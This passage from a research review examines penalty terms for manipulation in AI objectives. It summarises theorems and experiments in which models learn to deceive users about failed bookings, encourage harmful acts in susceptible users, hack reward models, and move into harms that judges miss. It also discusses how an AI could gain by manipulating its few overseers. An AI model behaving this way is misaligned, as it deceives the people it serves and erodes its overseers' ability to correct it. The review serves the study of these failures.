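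The combination, which Nayebi calls lexicographic, is a weighted sum with weights far enough apart to give the same result as a strict priority. Finite weights are enough because he limits the task reward and assumes every irreversible step carries at least some fixed penalty. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 meet his conditions.

He proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and avoids irreversible effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. Unlike the incentive in the off-switch game, this result doesn't require the assistant to be uncertain or the human to be rational.

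Nayebi shows that an assistant can accept correction and still do harm. To rule this out, he assumes that shutting down is not itself harmful on average and that the human is vigilant, meaning that she stops a plan whenever stopping it is the better choice given what she knows. But she may know little, because the truth term penalises only false statements, and an assistant that says nothing about a plan's risks still gets the full score on that term. The assistant can therefore still influence the second factor in the override rate, which is whether the user notices.

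Nayebi extends the proof to objectives that a system has learned imperfectly, provided the total score is never off by more than some amount ε in any situation. If an assistant uses the weights above and maximises its learned score perfectly, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most 12.8ε, or about 13% when ε is 0.01. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this limit, but a worst-case bound on ε is hard to guarantee for a neural network, which may be accurate on average and badly wrong in unusual cases.

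As stated, the theorem's extension to many rounds covers only assistants that give very little weight to future rewards. It requires each of three safety margins, which Nayebi calculates from the weights, to be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round, where γ is the discount factor. The smallest margin is always less than a quarter of that reward, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The robot arm learned with a discount factor of 0.97.

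Nayebi bases his argument for separate terms partly on the result that no single reward can satisfy all the standard requirements for corrigibility in every environment where an agent can overwrite its own reward and some disasters score well. His five terms also add up to a single number, but the assistant in his one-round game can only act, wait or shut down, so it cannot overwrite its reward. The proof therefore supports including terms about deference more than it supports the idea that keeping the terms separate makes a system safe.

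### Ten overseers among a million users

Most people who use a system have no power to shut it down or change its objective. Clark argues that this creates a gap in any objective that protects users on average, because the few people who do have that power hardly affect the average.

The argument concerns a system with what Clark calls a settled goal, meaning that it expects no benefit from anyone's corrections. An override is purely a risk to such a system, so anything that makes one less likely has some value to it. If its goal includes human welfare, it can't gain by destroying the people it serves, but it might still gain by manipulating the few who could stop it.

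Suppose a system has 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom can override it, and its manipulation term is the average over all users of a score from 0 to 1. If it manipulates those 10 overseers as strongly as possible and no one else, the average rises by 0.00001. If avoiding overrides adds 0.001 to the main objective, the penalty outweighs that gain only when the term's weight, λm, is above 100. At a weight of 100, influencing every user by a barely noticeable 0.01 would incur a penalty of 1, a thousand times the gain from manipulating the overseers. Raising the weight therefore suppresses mild influence on everyone long before it protects the overseers.

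In Clark's version, the welfare goal deters the manipulation only if

N ≤ μ × ρ

Here N is the system's net gain as a share of its whole goal, ρ is the overseers' share of the population, and μ is the share of an overseer's own welfare that the manipulation destroys. Since μ is at most 1, the goal can deter manipulation only if ρ is at least as large as N. With 10 overseers in a million people, it deters manipulation only for gains of up to 0.001%. Clark estimates that leading AI laboratories and their regulators have about 20,000 staff in total, which gives a ρ of about 0.0000025 in a population of 8.1 billion.

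The argument holds only if the goal adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight and the manipulation harms only the overseers. If everyone is worse off when somebody captures their regulators, as many accounts of political freedom hold, the loss grows with the population and the argument fails. It also fails if the goal gives enough extra weight to whoever is worst off, or forbids manipulating any overseer. The formula also assumes that the most the system could achieve equals the population's total welfare, so it may not apply to a system with modest effects. The system must also be able to influence the overseers without influencing many others. A campaign that worked through public opinion would affect far more people, which would increase the penalty.

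Clark gives no estimate of N. If manipulating the overseers loses the system more than it gains, N is not positive and the system has no reason to try. The preprint therefore identifies a weakness in averaged penalties without showing that any real system would exploit it. Giving more people the power to override would also help. With 200 overseers in a community of 10,000, the goal could deter gains of up to 2%.

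Overseers may also intervene less because they have good reason to trust the system. Clark separates this from manipulation by asking whether the system would still gain if the overseers had an accurate view of its conduct. If the bookkeeper's client has stopped correcting entries because they are right, an accurate view changes nothing, but if she has stopped because the errors are hard to see, it would lead her to start correcting them again. Clark concedes that overseers can't tell from the system's behaviour alone which is happening, and that the test becomes less useful as systems grow too capable for people to evaluate.

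The main exit that Clark concedes is for a system that values correction. If it expects its overseers to catch errors that it would otherwise make, manipulating them means losing that help. Writing F for the value of the lost corrections, the condition becomes

N ≤ μ × ρ + F

and F does not shrink as the population grows. In the example with 10 overseers, corrections worth 0.002 would outweigh a gain of 0.001, with no need for a large λm. Clark conjectures that settled goals are the normal case in current systems, but admits that training on human feedback, in which people catch a model's errors, could teach it to expect useful corrections. The protection may not last, however. A system could accept corrections while it is still learning and manipulate its overseers later, and F falls as the system becomes more competent and has fewer errors left for them to catch.

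## Can manipulation be measured well enough to penalise?

A composite objective requires a number for how much the system manipulates its users, and Clark's condition requires one for how badly manipulation harms an overseer. Both numbers are hard to obtain, not least because researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

### Definitions and numbers

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* sorts existing definitions by whether they require an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness or harm. For the philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors, a manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. On Marcia Baron's less demanding account, a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not be aware of manipulating anyone. Robert Noggle's review of the philosophical literature describes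 three common accounts, which treat manipulation as pressure, trickery, or influence that bypasses reason.

A penalty has to measure something that differs between policies, so it can't be based on incentives. An incentive is part of the training set-up and is the same for every policy that training could produce. Penalising it would change every policy's score by the same amount and leave the optimiser's choice unchanged. Designers can still remove the incentive instead of penalising the behaviour, as Farquhar and colleagues do.

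Intent varies between policies, and some researchers define it without assuming that a system has a mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner roughly count an action as intended if the system had alternatives and none looked better, given its goals and its model of the world. But nobody can simply inspect a language model to find its goals or world model. Kenton and colleagues suggest asking whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For the news assistant, engineers could simulate a user whose tastes are unaffected by what she reads. If an assistant trained with her drops the alarming headlines it otherwise serves, it was probably using them to change people's tastes. That would be useful to know, but the test takes a second training run, and its yes-or-no result isn't a quantity that an optimiser could reduce step by step.

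Asking people whether they noticed any influence is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because people tend to agree with what a question suggests and few know how a recommender works. A penalty that rose with the share of users who said the assistant was steering them would also backfire, because the assistant could lower it by steering them less visibly. A measure of covert influence would have to compare the influence people noticed with the influence that occurred, so it would need a separate measure of the latter.

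Of the proposed features of manipulation, harm is the easiest to quantify. One definition compares how a person fares with how she would have fared if the system had not acted. But people dispute whether manipulation has to be harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people rarely bother to change a default, and some would call that a beneficial manipulation. Measuring false statements instead would miss manipulation that uses only true ones, such as telling a friend about real, recent plane crashes to keep her from flying.

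### Tactics and effects

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both what a model did and what happened to the people it talked to. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with the language model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and others read a set of cards. Both groups then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

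The model always had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. With one group of participants, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. With another, it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

The first measure was the share of replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. A second language model identified the tactics. The researchers had checked its labels against human annotations on public policy conversations, so they used it only for the public policy studies. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

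The second measure was how often people changed their views or acted. In the public policy studies, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards on most outcomes, but there was no significant difference between the two versions. If a penalty had produced the same drop in tactics, the manipulation score would have improved by 71% with no detectable change in how far people were swayed. This is an analogy, because the researchers changed the model's instructions and did not penalise it. In the other two subjects, the instructions to manipulate did increase some effects, with more people hardening their existing view on an investment and more reversing their view on a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of tactics does not consistently predict their success.

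Neither counting manipulative tactics nor measuring the effect on people isolates manipulation. The count gives a clumsy appeal to fear the same weight as one that works. The measured effect includes people who changed their minds for good reasons, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy". They argue that tactics are still worth counting because manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A designer has to decide whether to penalise all manipulative tactics or only harmful ones before choosing a weight for the manipulation term.

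Two further results complicate any penalty based on such measurements. Conversations with simulated participants contained more of the tactics than conversations with real ones, so a count from simulation would have been too high even before any system was trained against the judge. In the health studies, the model without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing leanings. But the cards favoured one side, so the same conversations might have shown a positive effect if compared with neutral cards or no information.

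### Influence compared with what?

Every measure of influence compares what happened with a baseline. Suppose the news assistant's user picks politics 60% of the time when she installs the app and 70% a year later. A year of randomly chosen articles would have left her at 55%, and a year of reading a newspaper's front page at 70%. The assistant has then moved her by 10 points compared with where she started, by 15 points compared with the random articles, and not at all compared with the front page.

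The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, which a platform can try to estimate from her earliest choices. But this baseline gives the assistant an incentive to keep her tastes fixed. If she has a child and starts to care about schools, the penalty favours continuing to offer her restaurant reviews.

Carroll and colleagues, whose 2022 recommender experiment penalised changes in taste, call this baseline very crude and add another. They would like to know how a person's tastes would develop if she could see all the available content, take it in, and choose freely. No one can collect such data, so they use the tastes she would develop with a random recommender instead, and call the resulting changes "natural".

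Random selection removes the recommender's choices but keeps the platform's catalogue, so what counts as natural still depends on the platform. If 80% of the articles are celebrity gossip, a taste for gossip may count as natural. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists other ways to imagine the absence of a recommender, including a feed in reverse chronological order, a competitor's product and no platform at all. The same paper considers the possibility that people would naturally become more polarised. A recommender that kept them moderate would then be penalised for it, unless the designers judged which changes are good.

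Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers who penalise side effects face the same choice of baseline. A kitchen robot, for example, might be penalised for side effects measured as changes from a baseline. If the baseline is the kitchen as the robot found it, the robot gains by stopping people from eating the cake on the table. If the baseline is the kitchen as it would have been without the robot, the robot has a reason to let the curtains burn after putting out a fire. The second problem also applies to the random recommender. If the news assistant has awakened an interest in science that random articles would not have, it keeps being penalised until the user loses interest again.

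One way to avoid choosing a baseline is to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. This would classify a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn more as manipulative, because its purpose is to change what students believe. Another way is to ask users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Their own wishes would then set the standard, but the platform may lose money by respecting them. The later question is also flawed because users whose tastes have changed will judge the change by their new tastes.

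### A test with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues used both baselines at once. They represented a user's tastes and each item of content as directions on a circle. Engagement with an item was the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The simulated users' initial tastes were centred on 130°. Users did not always choose the item they liked best, and how reliably they chose it depended on their tastes. Reliability was highest for tastes near 270°, with a lower peak at 80°. Because a recommender can get more engagement from reliable users, the simulation rewarded it for moving users' tastes to 270°.

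After each choice, users adjusted their tastes to better suit the feed they expected, which they thought would contain even more of whatever was already common in the current one. With random recommendations, most users drifted to the nearer peak, at 80°. The long-horizon recommender that maximised engagement pushed them towards the other peak.

To turn such a shift into a number, Carroll and colleagues calculated, for each item a user picked:

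distance = engagement by her current tastes − engagement by her baseline tastes

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's tastes from 130° to 270°, and she picks an item at 270°. Her engagement is 1 by her current tastes and the cosine of 140°, or −0.77, by her initial tastes, so the distance between the two is 1.77. If her tastes would have drifted to 80° with random recommendations, the distance from that baseline is 1.98.

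This distance measures how badly the items would suit the tastes she might otherwise have had, which can differ from how far her tastes have moved. If the same user picked an item at 200°, halfway between her old and new tastes, the engagement would be 0.34 judged by either set of tastes, so the distance would be zero even though her tastes had turned by 140°. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace this one.

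The objective subtracts both distances from engagement. If a is the penalty weight for the initial baseline and b the weight for the random one, substituting the formula above gives

(1 − a − b) × current engagement + a × engagement by initial tastes + b × engagement by random-baseline tastes

The equal weights in the experiment correspond to setting a and b to one third each. If both were one half, current engagement would drop out. The paper describes the combination as a way of hedging between several reasonable ideas of value. The experiment doesn't show that a third is the right weight for a change in someone's tastes.

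They first trained recommenders with direct access to the simulated users. No platform has that, so they also trained a neural network on 7,500 records of ten choices each, which contained only what users had seen and picked. The network learned to predict how tastes would change, and the researchers then used it in place of the simulated users to train a second set of recommenders. They also gave the network the rule by which tastes lead to choices. Without some such assumption, many different tastes could explain the same choices. The network still did well when the rule was somewhat inaccurate, but it did worse with larger errors.

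The results for the long-horizon recommenders, as measured on the simulated users themselves, were:

| Trained on | Penalty | Engagement, current tastes | Engagement, initial tastes | Engagement, random-baseline tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | No | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Simulated users | Yes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Learned model | No | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
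| Learned model | Yes | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

With direct access, the penalty more than doubled the sum but cut engagement by 30%, a loss Carroll and colleagues call slight. With the learned model, the sum rose from 3.36 to 15.52.

### The score was also the target

The penalised recommenders trained to maximise the sum in the last column, so one would expect them to score higher on it than recommenders that trained on engagement alone. The increase shows that the optimiser worked and that the learned model was accurate enough to train with, but not that users were less manipulated. If the designers had chosen an absurd baseline, such as a fixed taste of 0° for everyone, successful training would have raised the sum too.

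The plots of users' tastes are better evidence. They show a real improvement in this simulation, because the unpenalised recommender was shifting users' tastes towards those that were easiest to satisfy. But the plots cannot show whether keeping tastes close to these baselines would mean less manipulation of real people, whose tastes may not have a fixed starting point or a natural course.

A platform would also have to grade its recommenders without seeing anyone's true tastes. Carroll and colleagues tested this by having the learned model estimate the same sums:

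| Recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on simulated users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on learned model, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The model ranked each penalised recommender above its unpenalised counterpart, which is what the researchers wanted to establish. But it overestimated the sums for both unpenalised systems. An auditor who required an estimated sum of at least 7 would have approved a recommender whose true sum was 3.36.

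Most of that error comes from the random baseline. Measured by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, the true engagement was −1.83, but the model's estimate was +1.48. The estimate therefore implied that users with those tastes would have liked what the recommender served, when they would have disliked it. This term is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how each user's tastes would have developed with a recommender she never used. In a separate test, the model was somewhat worse at predicting this than at its other tasks.

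The model also misranked the two penalised recommenders. It scored the one trained on the model's own simulations slightly higher, although the true sums favoured the other. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if a system learns to exploit errors in the model that grades it.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a designer can rule out such exploitation altogether. It calls a true reward and its proxy "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such policies exist, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

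The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy omits only the kitchen, which is worth no more than either room it counts.

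The proxy is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Suppose the robot can instead clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time and no other room scores 0.5 on both measures. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure, so the two measures rank these options in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. On a graph of those frequencies, policies with equal proxy scores lie on parallel straight lines, as do policies with equal true scores. If the two sets of lines have different slopes,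 some small change of policy will raise one score and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

A manipulation score is a proxy of this kind. Suppose guilt-tripping, false urgency and misleading omissions are equally harmful, but a judge detects only the first two. An assistant that guilt-trips users in half its replies scores 0.5 and does 0.5 units of harm. If it switches to misleading omissions in every reply, its score falls to 0 and the harm doubles. A penalty on the score would reward this displacement.

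A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the judge gave omissions 90% of the weight they deserve, an assistant could switch from guilt-tripping in 95% of replies to omissions in all of them. The judge's score would fall from 0.95 to 0.90 while harm rose from 0.95 to 1. The theorem applies equally to this small error and the previous large one, because it depends only on whether the two measures ever disagree. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and suggest that later work could ignore small disagreements.

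They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because training may not reach the policies on which the measures disagree. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. The proofs cover environments with finitely many situations and actions, where rewards depend only on the current situation and action. This includes a person whose tastes change over years only if her tastes are modelled as part of the situation.

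The exception is a finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently. For any such list, some informative proxy is unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. Five finished versions of an assistant, from which a company must choose one, would be such a list. But the theorem only proves that a suitable score exists. To confirm that its own score is suitable, the company would need to know how the five versions compare on actual manipulation, and if it knew that, it could pick the best one without a score. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before release.

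### Scores from different settings

A measure that works in one setting may also say little about another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six language models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. They varied how far the instructions permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain or lose, and how hard it was to succeed honestly or persuade the other side. Each environment had its own measure:

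| Environment | What counted as manipulation | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | Overstating one's valuation by more than 10% | Penalty for misstatement |
| Village fund | Keeping tokens back from a common pool | Instructions |
| Debate | Moving jurors at least 10 points towards the false side | Jurors' prior beliefs |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer | Quality of the product |
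| Committee | Extra rating points for a secretly favoured candidate | Strength of the candidate |
| Email sorting | Hiding important messages on one topic | Instructions |

For the first five environments, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. They compared each pair of rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of environments and was negative for four of them. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales.

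Individual models are similarly uneven across tasks. In the bargaining game, Llama 3.3 70B lied least often, in 9.5% of cases. In the email task it hid more than any other model, even when instructed never to let a message's topic affect how it handled the message. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing in the email task but ranked in the middle in debate, sales and committee work.

With only six models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the ten exceeded 0.55. The average over all ten pairs makes a strong general tendency to manipulate unlikely, but a weak one could have gone undetected. The measures also differ in what they capture. Keeping tokens back is selfish but need not mislead anyone, and the debate measure depends on success while the sales measure does not. Some of the disagreement between rankings may therefore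 come from these differences. Whatever the cause, a low score in one setting would be weak evidence about the others, which is a problem for a designer who wants one manipulation term for all settings.

Zaman and colleagues propose that the main driver of the behaviour depends on how a model could gain from it. Task difficulty mattered most where the model could gain by distorting facts, as in sales, while instructions and penalties mattered more where it could gain by misrepresenting or misusing its own actions. They correctly predicted the results of the email task from this rule before running it. The evidence for the general pattern is weaker than that success suggests, because a statistical test that allows for the small number of tasks gives a p-value of 0.106. Even so, the sales results alone show that the choice of test cases matters when tuning a penalty. Tests that used only good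 products would have found less to penalise, because an honest answer about a good product does not endanger the sale.

All the other players in these environments were language models or scripts, so the scores measure what the tested models tried to do, not what would have happened to people. The researchers also did not measure whether the tested models behaved differently because they recognised a test.

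An exact measure made it possible to penalise every misstatement in the bargaining game, because the game gave each player a true valuation. At the highest penalty, which made lying a losing strategy, the five models that reason through a problem before answering almost stopped lying. Llama, the only model that doesn't reason first, lied about as often as before.

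## Do penalties change trained language models?

The language models in the bargaining game faced the penalty while playing, without being retrained. In a composite objective, the penalty acts earlier, by changing the model's parameters during training. Researchers test whether this works by comparing a model trained with a penalty to one trained the same way without it. Other researchers have studied what a model learns when its objective contains no protection for the user.

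### Models trained on user ratings

Developers usually tune chatbots on ratings from paid reviewers, but thumbs-up ratings from users are cheaper and more plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model supplied their ratings. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, with the ratings as the only objective.

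The conversations took place in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that it worked, or question the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
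| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, the simulated users were built to reward it, and the researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic.

They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Only a small share rated harmful encouragement highly, and the background notes for these users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes did not describe them as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

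A manipulation term could in principle deter this, because the penalty for each susceptible user would count against the better rating from that user. But harm to so few users barely changes an average, as with Clark's ten overseers. If manipulation scores 1 for each susceptible user and 0 for everyone else, the average score is 0.02.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix in examples from public safety datasets, which pair better answers with worse ones. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

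The other remedy was to filter the conversations before each round of training, removing those that the language model GPT-4o-mini rated as harmful. The researchers tried giving the model a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale, with anything rated above 2 removed. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations and used them as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

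In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This is harder to detect, because users who stay home may never learn that the booking failed, whereas travellers without a ticket will eventually discover the lie.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter's judge often missed subtle manipulation. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

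Filtering differs from subtracting a penalty from the reward. Suppose that training reinforces replies with a reward above 0.5, discourages those below it, and gives a harmful but popular reply a reward of 1. A filter deletes that reply, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the reward to 0.7, so the reply still becomes more common, while a penalty of 0.8 lowers it to 0.2, so the reply becomes rarer. The version that kept harmful conversations as bad examples comes closest to a penalty, but it has no weight that sets how much user satisfaction offsets a unit of harm.

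The experiment therefore doesn't show that a penalty would have failed. But a penalty that relied on the same judge would have the same problem, because it wouldn't apply to replies the judge labels harmless.

### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues also gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. The models often scored no worse than before training, even when they had trained only with susceptible users. The therapy model's scores did not change when 2% of its training users were susceptible.

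The likely reason is that the harmful behaviour depended on cues about the user that the test questions did not contain. Adding safety data improved the models' test scores but left their behaviour in the therapy setting largely unchanged, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

A judge that read conversations like those used in training could identify the harm in the therapy and politics settings, where it was blatant. But outsiders rarely have access to such conversations, so usually only the developer could run this check.

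Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their own supposed benefit. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its replies, so it can't establish whether the model had adopted high ratings as its own goal.

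The experiment used simulated users and models that are now old, so it can't show how often real users would reward manipulation. The risk does exist outside simulations, since OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### Subtracting a score for the behaviour

A more direct approach adds a penalty for the unwanted behaviour to the reward. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from the internal activity of a reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training. They then subtracted the classifier's score from the reward. Optimising for the adjusted reward made several open-source language models less sycophantic. This penalty is very close to the manipulation term in the composite objective, with the classifier's score as the proxy.

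Such a penalty covers only the behaviour that its designers had in mind beforehand. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let the list of penalties grow during training. Their reward was

reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalised behaviours in the reply

The preference score came from a reward model trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checked every reply against the current list. A penalty was removed once none of the sampled replies triggered it.

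The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, for 200 steps on each of two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. For comparison, they trained the same model on the preference score alone. They graded both versions with outside benchmarks not used in training. MindEval scores counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench scores stories from 0 to 100.

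| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score near the end | Preference score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Preference score only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Preference score only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, the penalised model ended with a lower preference score but a better benchmark score than the unpenalised model. The unpenalised model's preference score kept rising while its benchmark score fell, which suggests it had learned to exploit the reward model.

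### Which habits fell and which came back

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the "Okay" openings spread in the same way until a penalty that covered them was added.

Baldo and colleagues collected 20 penalties in the counselling run, then checked the penalised and unpenalised models against all of them on 1,000 conversations kept out of training. Over 90% of the unpenalised model's replies triggered at least one penalty. Its replies triggered more than four penalties on average, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model, so the penalties reduced the unwanted habits but didn't eliminate them.

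The most common habits were the hardest to remove. Three of them persisted at low rates until the end of training: telling patients what they had supposedly realised, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler. Rarer habits, such as reassuring patients that an exercise would not be a burden, disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties were dropped from the list.

When a penalty is retired, the behavior it discouraged may return. In the story-writing run, the system added a penalty for padding stories at step 25, later retired it, and had to add it again at step 45. Saunders and colleagues saw something similar in Pong, where learners that had stopped encountering a penalty began to forget what they had learned from it.

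The list also contains signs of displacement. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explaining too much, and they were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. They cover unrequested science, the reasons for suggesting a tool, short lectures on symptoms, how a technique works, and long explanations before a proposal. A separate check was supposed to reject any penalty that overlapped with an existing one. Either that check missed duplicates, or the model kept shifting to similar forms of the same habit. The published results don't show which happened.

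A further experiment gives clearer evidence that new bad habits replace the ones that training discourages. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the reward model's training data, in which only the better reply avoided the penalised habits. They then trained a new counselling model using the corrected reward model and no penalties. Its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits found in it were new.

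### How much the benchmark gain means

The judge that counted the habits had also enforced the penalties during training, so the count is not an independent measure. The counselling benchmark is better evidence. The model that proposed the penalties also graded it, but two other language models regraded the same conversations and found gaps at least as large.

Even so, part of the gain comes from overlap between the benchmark and the penalties. One of MindEval's five criteria asks whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases, which is what many of the penalties target. On that criterion, the penalised model scored 3.66 near the end and the unpenalised one 2.52. On the other four, the averages were 3.89 and 3.60, so excluding that criterion reduces the overall gap from 0.45 to 0.29.

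Stopping training early would have recovered much of the rest. At its best point in training, the unpenalised model averaged 3.79 on those four criteria, 0.10 below the penalised model's final result. But a developer would need a good benchmark to know when to stop, and the penalties also helped the model reach a higher peak score.

For each task, the published comparison has one run without penalties and one with a penalty weight of 0.5. It is strong evidence that the penalties changed how the model writes, but weaker evidence that patients would be better off. Most of the penalised habits are stylistic. Telling patients what they had realised, the habit closest to improper influence, was among those that persisted.

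### A penalty with nothing on the other side

In the counselling experiment, the preference score rewarded the model for continuing to write useful replies. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested a penalty without such a reward. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In one condition, the only training signal was a penalty for steps that produced an error, and the share of theorems proved fell to almost zero in all three runs.

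The paper calls this the inaction trap. A model that attempts nothing makes no errors, so it gets the best possible score. In the same experiment, models trained on any of the three signals without a penalty had some success in every run. Adding credit for progress to the penalty completely rescued one run, but the other two still collapsed.

A composite objective also rewards the main task, which normally keeps the agent from avoiding penalties by doing nothing. The task reward may still fail to prevent this on hard tasks if the penalty is too large. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts, for a reward of 1, and breaks two rules per attempt, at a penalty of 0.1 each. The expected reward of trying is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so doing nothing, which earns 0, is better. If the agent could succeed 30% of the time, trying would be worth +0.1, but it may never become that good if it stops trying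 first.

The training method can make this more likely. Like the method Yao and colleagues used, it compares several attempts at the same task, so when all of them fail, it favours the one that did the least.

Li and Shi therefore combine the penalty with a reward for completing the task and a credit for the action that complies with each rule, such as reading a file before overwriting it. They also give the agent a few scripted demonstrations of compliance, and the penalties and credits fade out once it complies reliably. On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on task outcomes broke a rule in nearly every attempt, while the full method brought violations close to zero and kept success high. With the penalty but without the credits and demonstrations, results varied from run to run.

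The demonstrations matter because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. In one test, an agent had to read a permissions file and request access before it could change a protected document. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the file, even when its instructions stated the rule, so methods that relied only on rewards never succeeded. One demonstration raised success on new cases to 100%.

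A more realistic test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a real computer system. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory. Averaged over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Measure | Rewarded for results only | With the penalty method |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
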